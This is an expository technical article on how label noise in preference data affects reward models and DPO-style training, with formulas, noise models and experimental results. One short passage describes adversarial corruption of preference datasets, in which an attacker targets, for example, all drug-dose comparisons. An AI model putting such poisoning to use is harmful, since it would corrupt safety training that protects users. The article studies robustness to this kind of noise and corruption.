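# Noisy human feedback and the generalisation of preference models: why there is still no full theory

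## What are preference models, and what counts as noise in their feedback?

A preference model predicts which of two responses to the same prompt a judge would prefer. Companies that build chatbots rely on such models in the later stages of training. A freshly pretrained language model can continue almost any text, but that is different from answering helpfully or declining a dangerous request, and nobody has written a formula that defines those behaviours. Training on comparisons avoids the need for one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, points out that a rater may be unsure whether an answer deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1 but still be confident about which of two answers is safer or more accurate.

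Developers collect comparisons from hired raters, other AI systems or automatic checkers, and train models on them. Many of these comparisons are wrong. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) put the share at 20 to 40 percent of the pairs in use. Training on this data still helps, up to a point. Researchers have run experiments to find where that point lies for a given kind of error and a given model, but they have so far worked it out mathematically only in special cases.

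### From one comparison to a score

Suppose the prompt is "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?" One response says three or four days and advises cooling the rice quickly, while the other says two weeks. A rater picks the first. The dataset stores the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response as a triple (x, y⁺, y⁻). It usually doesn't record a grade, a reason or how sure the rater was. One common dataset, Anthropic-Helpful, has about 161,000 training records of this form.

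To learn from such records, a developer needs an assumption about how the quality of responses turns into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from match results. It gives every response a hidden score r(x, y) and sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 in score gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance of winning, a gap of 2 gives it 88 percent, and a gap of 4 gives it 98 percent.

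A reward model is a neural network that estimates these scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard construction: take a language model that has already had some fine-tuning, and add one layer on top that outputs a single number r̂(x, y). Training then adjusts the network to make the following loss small on average over the dataset:

−log σ(r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻)).

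The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. A positive margin means that the model ranks the pair the way its label does. The loss is 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 2.13 at a margin of −2, so pairs that the model ranks against their labels dominate the sum. The loss and the model's predictions depend only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so a reward of 3.7 means nothing by itself. Adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt would change neither the loss nor any prediction.

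In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer next trains the policy, the language model that writes the responses, to earn high scores from the reward model. The training objective subtracts a penalty of β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and a reference policy, normally a copy of the model from before this stage. The divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing responses unlike any that the raters compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

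### Training without a separate reward model

RLHF is laborious, because the developer must train several models and keep generating text throughout. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the derivation is short enough to follow. Write π for the policy and π₀ for the reference policy. For any reward r, the policy that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty has an exact form:

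π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But solve the equation for the reward and it becomes

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x),

and Z depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z cancels. What is left is a preference probability written entirely in terms of the policy, and a developer can fit it to the comparisons directly:

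−log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)) ).

In DPO, the implicit reward of a response is β log(π/π₀). If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.5 the preferred response's implicit reward exceeds the other's by 0.69, and the predicted chance that a judge prefers it is two in three. A policy trained by DPO is therefore also a preference model, even though nobody built one separately.

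DPO can amplify the effect of wrong labels because it weights each comparison's update by σ(−margin), which is larger when the margin is negative. Suppose the policy already ranks a pair correctly with a margin of 2. If the label is correct, the weight is 0.12. If the label is reversed, the computed margin is −2 and the weight is 0.88, which is more than seven times as large and pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

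Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) observed in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that learning from comparisons is binary classification, the task of sorting cases into two classes, and that the classification literature offers many losses besides the logistic one used in DPO. Each loss is a function f(z) of the reward margin z. The logistic function gives DPO, the squared function gives identity preference optimisation (IPO), and the hinge function gives sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). The table gives the value of each loss at four margins.

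| Method | f(z) | z = −2 | z = 0 | z = 2 | z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| IPO (squared) | (z − ½)² | 6.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 12.25 |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − z) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three losses are substitutes for the one we would ideally minimise, the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrongly ranked pair and 0 for a correctly ranked one. The 0-1 loss is a step function, so it has no slope for gradient descent to follow. The substitutes differ in how they treat a pair that is already ranked correctly. The logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so a model that can satisfy every label will go on widening its margins without limit. The hinge loss is flat beyond a margin of 1, while the squared loss rises again if the margin overshoots its target. *Cal-DPO* (2024), which proposes a way to recalibrate such losses, notes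 that IPO and SLiC do not need the Bradley-Terry assumption.

Formulas vary between papers. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) sets IPO's target margin at ½, as in the table. Tang and colleagues set it at 1, but rescaling β turns one version into the other. The difference in SLiC is more substantial. The original method, in *SLiC-HF* (2023), had an adjustable margin and a second term that keeps the model close to its earlier fine-tuning, so a theorem about the hinge loss alone covers only part of it.

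### What generalisation means here

Im and Li measure generalisation by pairwise error, which they call population risk. Each new prompt with two new responses scores 1 if the reward margin is zero or negative, and 0 if it is positive. The pairwise error is the average score over all the pairs that might be drawn. A model that misranks 80 out of every 1,000 new pairs has a pairwise error of 8 percent.

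When some training labels are wrong, a preference model that fits them more closely can be less accurate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 training comparisons have the wrong label. A network that reproduces all 1,000 labels fits the data perfectly but ranks 200 pairs incorrectly, while a network that ranks every pair correctly matches only 800 labels and so looks worse on the training data.

The same problem affects test sets, whose labels tend to come from the same sort of judges. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the maximum achievable accuracy in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. If η is the probability that a judge prefers the first response of a pair, no model can agree with a new label on that pair more often than the larger of η and 1 − η, and the maximum accuracy is the average of that larger number over all pairs. For example, if judges favour one response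 90 percent of the time on half of the pairs and 60 percent of the time on the other half, the maximum is 75 percent. A model that reaches it picks the response most judges prefer on every pair, so its pairwise error against the majority choice is zero, but its measured error on a benchmark with such labels would be 25 percent.

A low pairwise error does not guarantee good responses either. Under DPO, the margin is positive whenever the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is higher than it was under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 4 percent and the rejected one 8 percent, and training moves these to 3 and 4 percent. The ratio has risen from 0.5 to 0.75, so the margin is positive and the pair counts as correct, even though both responses have become less likely and the rejected one is still more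 likely than the preferred one. For this reason, Wills and colleagues warn against treating preference accuracy as a measure of response quality.

Researchers therefore judge the policy by separate measures. Gao and colleagues use the win rate, which is the share of test prompts on which the trained policy's response beats the starting model's. Theorists tend to prefer the suboptimality gap, which is the true reward of the best policy minus that of the learned one. Both measures depend heavily on coverage, which is how well the training comparisons represent the responses the preference model will later score. An optimised policy produces new kinds of responses, and raters may have compared few like them.

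### What counts as a wrong label

The noise rate, ε, is the share of comparisons whose recorded label disagrees with the true one, but the literature is divided on what "true" means. The Bradley-Terry model already treats labels as random. Under this model, a response that scores 1 point higher than another still loses 27 percent of the time, even if no judge makes a mistake. One can count these losses as noise, or treat them as normal behaviour by judges and reserve the word for additional errors.

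Gao and colleagues train a large reward model, treat it as the gold standard, and call a label noisy whenever it contradicts the gold ordering. Their noise therefore includes cases where the higher-scoring response loses by chance under the Bradley-Terry model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also uses "noisy preferences" to mean only Bradley-Terry randomness. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, instead count a label as noisy only if something external, such as distraction or deliberate tampering, reverses it after the judge has drawn it from a Bradley-Terry model of genuine human intention. On a dataset where every pair has a score gap of 2 and no label is reversed in this way, the noise rate is about 12 percent by the first convention and zero by the second. A theorem about "12 percent noise" is therefore hard to use without knowing which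 convention it follows.

The simplest noise model is random flips, which reverses each clean label with probability ε, regardless of the prompt and the responses. At ε = 0.2, about 200 labels in 1,000 are wrong. The label for the rice question, which has an obviously bad answer, is as likely to be flipped as the label for a close choice between two good poems. The model suits careless clicks and data-entry errors.

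Judges are also sometimes unsure which response is better. Adding a temperature T to the Bradley-Terry model captures this by making the better response win with probability σ(gap/T). For a score gap of 2, raising T from 1 to 4 raises the error rate from 12 to 38 percent. A gap of 0.5 gives a 38 percent error rate even at T = 1, so errors are more common on close pairs. The effect of a given temperature depends on the scale of the scores. Gao and colleagues needed a temperature of 0.9 to make 20 percent of labels wrong on a summarisation dataset, but 0.53 on a dialogue dataset. Im and Li call this kind of noise uncertain preference data and study it alongside random flips.

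Labels from an AI grader need a different noise model, since the grader may be perfectly consistent and still give scores that are slightly off. Gao and colleagues simulate this by adding an independent Gaussian error, with standard deviation δ, to the true score of each response and then preferring the response with the higher total. If the true scores differ by 2, the worse response is preferred about 8 percent of the time when δ is 1 and 24 percent of the time when δ is 2.

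In both of these models the chance of error depends on the pair, which strictly makes them cases of instance-dependent noise. Most authors who use the term mean flips whose probability varies with the prompt and the responses in a less tidy way. Xu and colleagues write p for the clean probability that a judge prefers the first response and ε(x) for the flip rate on that particular comparison, and the recorded label then favours the first response with probability

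(1 − ε(x))·p + ε(x)·(1 − p).

Suppose p, the underlying probability of preferring one response to the other, is 0.9 for two pairs. On a short, easy pair with a flip rate of 5 percent, the recorded preference for that response is 86 percent. On a long and tiring pair with a flip rate of 40 percent, it is only 58 percent. Their method estimates the flip rate from the length of the responses, how improbable the text is under the language model, and the reward margin.

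The harshest noise model assumes an adversary. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), an attacker sees the whole dataset and can then alter up to a fraction ε of its records in any way, including changing the compared items themselves. If ε is 1% and exactly 100 of 10,000 comparisons concern drug doses, the attacker can reverse all 100, whereas random flips at the same rate would reverse about one of them. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) combines an adversary with randomness. Each clean label is drawn at random, and the adversary then sees it and decides whether to flip it, up to a fixed total number of flips.

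A reward model can still fit the labels exactly if the temperature of the Bradley-Terry model changes, because this only divides all the scores by T, but it may not be able to if some labels are also flipped at random. For example, if three responses have true scores of 4, 2 and 0, and 10 percent of labels are flipped, the top response beats the middle one 80 percent of the time, the middle beats the bottom 80 percent of the time, and the top beats the bottom 89 percent of the time. Wills and colleagues show that scores can reproduce a set of preferences only if the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of winning) for the steps between responses add up to the log-odds for the direct comparison. Here the two steps are 1.42 each, but the direct comparison is 2.05 instead of 2.83. No assignment of scores fits all three figures, even though the order of the responses is intact. Statisticians call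 this misspecification, meaning that no member of the assumed family of models matches the process that produced the data. A bigger network would not fix it, because the problem comes from giving each response a single score. Genuine disagreement between raters can have the same effect.

Im and Li (2025) posed the open question of how to "theoretically characterize the impact of noisy feedback on the generalization of preference optimization". They partly answered it with a theorem that covers early-stopped training on data of a particular shape. A full theory would give a reasonably tight estimate of the pairwise error from the kind and rate of the noise, the comparisons, the model and the training procedure. It would have to rely on quantities that developers can measure before training, and hold for the networks they actually train.

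## What do experiments show about label noise?

Researchers have measured how often preference labels are wrong and have deliberately added errors to see how quickly a trained model gets worse. A theory has to agree with both kinds of result, although the published noise rates are less reliable than they appear.

### How often labels are wrong

The range of 20 to 40 percent comes from a table in which Gao and colleagues collected figures from six earlier papers. The table gives 19 to 37 percent for human raters, 15 to about 42 percent for AI graders, and 21 to 37 percent for reward models. Gao and colleagues define noise as disagreement with a ground truth, such as expert preferences. But their table does not list the reference labels used for each figure, and for the human raters the reference seems to have been just another person's label.

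The human figures match the results of *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which tested language models as graders of chatbot answers. Two people agreed 81 percent of the time when both named a winner and 63 percent of the time when ties counted as a possible verdict, which gives disagreement rates of 19 and 37 percent.

The rate at which two raters disagree differs from the rate at which each makes errors. If each rater errs independently with probability ε, they disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so 19 percent disagreement implies a noise rate of only about 11 percent. But raters who share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, will sometimes agree when both are wrong, and the true noise rate is then higher than this formula implies.

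Newer estimates have the same weakness. For *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data automatically, researchers had people and language models label the same pairs. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compares GPT-4.1's verdicts with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two chatbots' answers. When both named a winner, GPT-4.1's verdict matched the user's vote 2,298 times and was the opposite 1,102 times. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) looks at how often AI annotators give conflicting safety labels on the BeaverTails dataset. These labels are safety judgements, not comparisons, so they are only a rough guide.

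| Labels from | Compared with | Data | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Another person | MT-Bench, no ties | 19% |
| GPT-4 | A person | MT-Bench, no ties | 15% |
| A person | Another person | TaP | about 20% |
| A language model | A person | TaP | 10% to about 20% |
| A language model | Another language model | TaP | under 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | A site user | Chatbot Arena, no ties | 32% |
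| A language model | Another language model | BeaverTails safety labels | 10–20% |

In the TaP data, labels from different language models agree more with each other than with human labels. A developer who labels data with one model and checks it with another may therefore underestimate the noise.

Agreement among several graders is some evidence that a label is correct. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, three AI judges assessed each pair. Four people reviewed 50 pairs where the judges were unanimous and 50 where they split two to one. Where the people reached a consensus, the AI label matched it 77.4 percent of the time for the unanimous pairs and 57.9 percent for the split ones. The sample is small, but by this standard more than a fifth of the unanimous labels were wrong.

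### Raising the noise rate step by step

To study the effect of noise, an experimenter needs to know which labels are right. Gao and colleagues took the right labels from their gold reward model, a T5-XXL network with 11 billion parameters that they had trained on human comparisons. The policy was T5-Large, with 770 million parameters, and its tasks were summarising Reddit posts and continuing dialogues from Anthropic-Helpful.

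For each prompt, the researchers generated eight responses with the policy and grouped them into four pairs. They labelled each pair with the gold reward model, added one of the three kinds of noise (random flips, Bradley-Terry randomness with an adjustable temperature, or Gaussian errors in the scores), and trained the policy by DPO. They varied the noise rate from 5 to 50 percent and repeated each setting five to ten times. They measured the win rate using the gold model to compare responses.

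The win rate fell faster as the noise rate rose. Below 30 percent noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45 percent noise, where the labels are almost random, the trained policy still won more than half of its comparisons with the starting model. At 50 percent, where the labels contain no information, it won less than half.

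At equal noise rates, the three kinds of noise did about the same harm. One likely reason is that under all three, the better response in each pair is still more likely to be chosen, so with enough labels the majority would be right. Real errors may not follow this pattern, because a shared bias can make most raters choose the worse response.

The kind of noise did matter when Gao and colleagues tried to filter it out. They computed a confidence for each pair from the gap between its two gold scores and dropped pairs below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 keeps only pairs whose scores differ by at least 1.39. Filtering consistently improved the policy under Bradley-Terry and Gaussian noise, even though it removed more than half of the data, but it did not help against random flips.

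The difference depends on whether the errors are concentrated in close pairs. On the summarisation data, at the temperature that produces 20 percent noise overall, a pair with a score gap of 0.2 gets the wrong label 44 percent of the time, against 18 percent for a pair with a gap of 1.39. Removing close pairs therefore lowers the noise rate of the remaining data. Random flips are equally common in easy and close pairs, so filtering shrinks the dataset without changing its noise rate. Very strict filtering, at a threshold of 0.99, hurt under every kind of noise because it left too little data. Gao and colleagues measured confidence with the gold reward model, which developers don't have in practice, so developers would also find it harder to filter well.

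Regularisation, the standard remedy for overfitting, did not help. Raising β, which keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, did not reduce the damage and sometimes made the results worse. Raising the dropout rate (the share of a network's units that training switches off at random) significantly harmed performance. If the main problem were that the policy memorises wrong labels, one would expect at least one of these changes to help.

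### Flipped safety labels

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, reversed 0, 10, 20 or 30 percent of the training labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of about 30,000 comparisons that includes judgements of which response is safer. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and tested it on prompts from the untouched part of the data. They used GPT-4.1 mini to measure win rates and a separate safety classifier, MD-Judge, to measure how often the model gave an unsafe response.

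Besides ordinary DPO, they tested several variants meant to tolerate noise. Their own method, CompassDPO, tracks the reward margin during training. After a warm-up, it picks out the pairs that the policy ranks most strongly against their labels and blends in some of the loss for the opposite label. It also limits the influence of the pairs with the highest losses in each batch. Dr.DPO, an earlier variant, optimises a more conservative objective.

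| Labels flipped | DPO win rate | DPO unsafe | Dr.DPO unsafe | CompassDPO win rate | CompassDPO unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.2% | 57.1% | 17.0% | 59.9% | 13.0% |
| 10% | 45.1% | 60.8% | 19.9% | 58.2% | 17.0% |
| 20% | 43.2% | 66.3% | 24.6% | 56.5% | 18.9% |
| 30% | 41.8% | 69.1% | 32.0% | 55.1% | 22.1% |

DPO's win rate drops by only 2.4 points across the whole range of noise rates, but this is weak evidence of robustness because DPO had gained little over supervised fine-tuning alone. Pythia with supervised fine-tuning and no preference training had a win rate of 41.1 percent and gave unsafe responses 71.3 percent of the time. DPO lowered the unsafe rate by 14 points when trained on unflipped labels, but by only two points when 30 percent of the labels were flipped. Most of the benefit of preference training had therefore disappeared at a noise rate that Gao and colleagues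 found fairly harmless.

Liu and colleagues conclude that CompassDPO degrades more gracefully than its rivals, but most of its advantage is present before any labels are flipped. It performs better at every noise rate, and with 30 percent of labels flipped it is far safer than DPO with none flipped. Between 0 and 30 percent flips, CompassDPO's unsafe rate rises by 9 points and DPO's by 12, but CompassDPO loses twice as many points of win rate as DPO. CompassDPO's initial advantage might come from correcting errors already in the dataset, or from training this model better for reasons unrelated to noise, and the flip test can't distinguish between these explanations.

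Pythia may also be an unusually weak case. Ordinary DPO on unflipped labels reduced the unsafe rate of Llama-3.2-3B, a model of similar size, to 11 percent. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the flip test on Llama.

### Errors in the strength of a preference

Some datasets also record how much better the preferred response is. In HelpSteer2, the label is one of seven levels, from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better), with 0 for a tie. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues built reward models that use these levels in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026). The model learns scores as usual, and also learns how large a score difference has to be before raters move from one level to the next.

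One experiment with Llama-3.1-8B corrupted 25 to 100 percent of the training labels in two ways. The first method moved each affected label up or down by one level, as an overly generous or cautious rater might. The second replaced each affected label with one of the seven levels at random. The experiment tested the reward model itself rather than a policy, so the results are directly relevant to pairwise error. RewardBench, a standard benchmark, checks whether a reward model ranks known better responses higher.

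The share of corrupted labels differs from the noise rate ε because not every corruption reverses a preference. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses a preference. A random replacement reverses a preference with probability 3/7, turns it into a tie with probability 1/7, and otherwise leaves its direction unchanged. The second column of the table gives the resulting share of reversed preferences.

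| Labels corrupted | Reversed by random replacement | RewardBench, random replacement | RewardBench, one-level shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.828 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.829 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.808 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.846 |

Shifting every label by one level did no measurable harm. Errors about the strength of a preference seem to matter little as long as its direction stays correct, at least for a model that can adjust its thresholds. Replacing labels at random did much more harm, again mostly at high corruption rates. Raising corruption from 75 to 100 percent reduced accuracy more than raising it from 0 to 75 percent.

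Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance at 25 percent random corruption matches the clean baseline. It does on RM-Bench, a second benchmark (0.655 against 0.654), but it falls by four points on RewardBench. A difference that small is hard to interpret. The one-level-shift results also vary by almost four points, in no particular order, so some of the drop is probably chance variation between training runs.

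### Cleaning data that were noisy to begin with

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) studies the noise already present in preference data, without adding more. Its benchmark, PrefCleanBench, compares 13 ways of cleaning four public datasets. Some methods use an AI judge or a set of reward models to identify labels that look wrong, and others select data by simpler measures, such as prompt complexity. In the main experiment, Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B by DPO on each cleaned dataset and used a separate reward model to score its responses.

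The most reliable method used six publicly available reward models as a committee. If more than half of them preferred the rejected response, the pair counted as suspect. The table compares removing such pairs with flipping their labels, and also includes two other methods. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a column.

| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
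|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if most of the committee objects | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip if most of the committee objects | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove only if the whole committee objects | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Flipping the labels of the suspect pairs halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF. If these were ordinary pairs with reversed labels, flipping should work at least as well as removing them, because it keeps more data. Yeh and Li looked at 50 suspect pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had bad prompts: bare greetings, vague questions, or requests for product descriptions that gave no information about the products. The responses were generic or made up, and no label could turn them into useful training data. Some of the suspect labels were correct, so flipping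 them added errors.

Other results are harder to explain. Removing only the pairs that all six reward models reject made the model worse on three of the four datasets, although one would expect those pairs to be the most clearly wrong. On Anthropic-HH, a method that does not use the labels improved the result by keeping 6,000 prompts out of about 161,000 comparisons. The benefit of cleaning a dataset is therefore a poor estimate of how many wrong labels it contained.

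Yeh and Li conclude that removing 20 to 30 percent of the data works best, which is close to common estimates of the noise rate. Their results support this only weakly. When they removed the pairs with the smallest reward margins from UltraFeedback, the score was below the uncleaned baseline at every level from 10 to 40 percent, and it fell steadily as they removed more. The committee method, which removes the pairs that most of the committee rejected, did better. It raised the average score in 30 of 32 combinations of training algorithm and dataset, and in 15 of 20 combinations of base model and dataset. But Yeh and Li had no true labels to compare against, so they couldn't measure how many errors any method caught or how many correct labels it discarded.

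The models trained in these noise and cleaning experiments have between 770 million and 8 billion parameters. There seem to be no published comparable tests on current frontier models, although developers may have run them privately. The same curves may not apply to much larger networks, which can memorise more of their training data.

### What a theory would have to reproduce

In these experiments, performance tends to fall slowly at first and then collapse as the labels approach randomness. A theory in which the damage grows in proportion to ε would miss this pattern. The theory would also need to predict where the collapse begins, because Pythia had lost most of its safety gains by the time 30 percent of labels were flipped, while T5-Large was still doing well.

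A full theory can't depend on the noise rate ε alone. Gao and colleagues found that three kinds of noise did similar damage at the same rate, but only two responded to filtering. The noise rate could explain the similar damage but not the different responses to filtering. A full theory would also have to account for the loss function, since DPO and CompassDPO produced very different results from identical labels, and explain why stronger regularisation failed.

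### Injected and natural noise

Injected flips come on top of any errors a dataset already has. If 25 percent of the original labels are wrong, flipping 30 percent of all labels at random corrects some of those errors but creates new ones, for a total of 40 percent. An experiment described as covering 0 to 30 percent noise would then really cover 25 to 40 percent. This might partly explain why DPO lost its gains so early on the safety data. Gao and colleagues avoided the problem by using a reward model to define the correct labels, so their results measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

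Natural errors also tend to fall on particular kinds of cases. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), which studies a classifier rather than a preference model, compares symmetric noise, which treats all wrong answers alike, with noise that swaps an answer for one easily confused with it. An independent labeller disagreed with the original labels on 33 multiple-choice questions and chose the easily confused answer on 18 of them, or 55 percent. Picking among the wrong answers at random would be expected to give 27 percent.

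Symmetric noise of 3.5 percent lowered accuracy by an estimated 0.1 points, while the same amount of noise between easily confused answers lowered it by an estimated 1.3 points.

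## What do random label flips do to the best possible preference model?

Random flips are the easiest kind of noise to analyse, particularly if we assume unlimited data and a model that can represent any preference probability for any pair. Any errors must then come from the flips, because neither an unlucky sample nor a weak network can cause them.

### The flip formula

Let P be the probability that a judge prefers the first response of a pair. With the same flip rate for every pair, Xu and colleagues' formula for the recorded preference is (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P), which simplifies to

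P′ = P + (1 − 2P)ε.

With unlimited data, a model that minimises the logistic loss predicts the frequencies in its training labels, so it learns P′ instead of P. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves this for DPO. At ε = 0.2, a preference of 0.9 becomes 0.74, and the score gap between the two responses falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

The formula can also be written as P′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(P − ½). Flips move every probability the same fraction of the way towards one half (40 percent of the way at ε = 0.2). No probability crosses one half while ε is below 0.5, so the response that most judges prefer stays the favourite.

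Whether DPO tolerates random label flips depends on whether one measures its probabilities or its pairwise error. Liang and colleagues conclude from their theorem that DPO is not noise-tolerant, because the distance between P′ and P grows in proportion to ε. They are right about the probabilities, but the same theorem implies that the ideal DPO model has a pairwise error of zero at any noise rate below 50 percent.

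The score gaps, unlike the probabilities, shrink by different factors:

| True preference P | True gap | Gap at ε = 0.2 | Gap at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

At ε = 0.2, no gap can exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, however bad the worse response is. A response that 99 percent of judges would reject looks only slightly worse than one that 90 percent would reject.

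The formula also covers some errors that are not quite random. Suppose a rater favours whichever response appears first, erring 5 percent of the time when the better response is first and 35 percent when it is second. If the developer shuffles the order of each pair, the effect is the same as random flips at 20 percent. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this equivalence in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. Shuffling would not average out the bias in one of their motivating examples, a rater who always favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's, because that bias depends on the content of the responses rather than their position.

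### How smaller gaps change the policy

DPO turns score gaps into probabilities of producing each response. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and 90 percent of judges prefer the first. The ideal DPO policy then produces the first response with odds of (P′/(1 − P′))^(1/β). The table shows the resulting probabilities.

| Noise rate ε | Better response, β = 0.5 | Better response, β = 0.1 |
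|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 79% | 99.9% |
| 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 45% | 58% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

At β = 0.5 the policy gets worse fairly steadily as the noise rate rises. At β = 0.1 it hardly changes until the noise rate reaches about 40 percent, and then it collapses, much like the win rates that Gao and colleagues measured. Both values are realistic. Liang and colleagues tried both and found that 0.1 worked better for dialogue and 0.5 for summarisation.

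The table also suggests why raising β did not help in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Flips already pull the ideal policy towards the reference policy, and a larger β pulls it further in the same direction. Lowering β would counteract the flips, but no single value could undo them on every prompt, because flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. At ε = 0.2, a gap of 0.41 keeps 59 percent of its size, while a gap of 4.60 keeps 29 percent.

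Smaller gaps also make wrong labels harder to find. A common filter drops the pairs with the highest loss partway through training. Liang and colleagues calculate how close the model must already be to the ideal model for this to work. Suppose 60 percent of judges prefer the better response in each pair, and ε is 0.3. The ideal model gives a correct label a probability of 54 percent and a flipped label 46 percent. If the trained model puts the first four percentage points too low and the second four points too high, both labels have the same loss and the filter can't tell them apart. Without flips, the errors would have to reach ten points before this happened.

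### Three responses that no scores can fit

The ideal model described so far could assign a separate probability to every pair. Reward models and DPO policies instead give each response a single score, and random flips can produce preferences that no such scores fit, as in the earlier example with true scores of 4, 2 and 0.

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.8 and B beats C with probability 0.8. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap in each pair is 1.39, so A scores 2.77 above C and beats it with probability 0.941. After 20 percent of labels are flipped, the three probabilities become 0.68, 0.68 and 0.765. The corresponding gaps are 0.75, 0.75 and 1.18, but the last would have to be about 1.5 for the scores to be consistent. The optimum in *ROPO*'s theorem comes from minimising the loss separately for each pair, so a real DPO policy generally can't reach it when judges compare three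 or more responses to the same prompt.

The underlying preferences still come from scores. The mismatch arises because the model uses the logistic function σ(gap), while the noisy labels follow ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(gap). In theory, a developer who knew ε could build the second formula into the loss and recover the original scores.

A model that ignores the flips can't match the preferences on every pair exactly, so its fitted scores depend on which pairs the judges saw. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) studies pairs in which a policy generates both responses independently. It proves that if the Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce the preferences exactly, changing how often the policy produces each response can change the fitted score gaps, even with unlimited data. The next table applies this to A, B and C after 20 percent flips. With clean labels, every row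 would show gaps of 1.39 and 2.77.

| How often the policy produces A, B, C | Fitted A–B gap | Fitted A–C gap | Predicted chance that A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.73 | 1.45 | 81% |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.65 | 1.31 | 79% |
| 45%, 10%, 45% | 0.61 | 1.22 | 77% |

The differences here are modest, but flips still make a reward model sensitive to coverage in a way it otherwise wouldn't be. Developers often repeat RLHF in rounds, collecting new comparisons from the improved policy each time. With noisy labels, the scores can shift between rounds even if the judges and the noise rate stay the same.

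Flips are less likely to distort the order of the responses than the predicted win probabilities. Munos and colleagues also prove that the fitted scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the policy's responses. In the middle row, A wins 72 percent of its comparisons with B and C in the noisy data. The fitted scores also give 72 percent, although they underestimate A's chance against B and overestimate it against C. Flips shrink every average win rate towards one half by the same factor, so if the true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted scores keep the true order. This is an inference from their result and the flip formula, and it holds only for pairs sampled in this way.

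Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with one that reads both responses together and outputs a preference probability, which could represent P′ exactly. They look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Random flips shrink every win probability's distance from one half by the same factor, so they don't change that policy unless there is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. With such a penalty, flipping 20 percent of the labels has the same effect as making the penalty 1.67 times as large.

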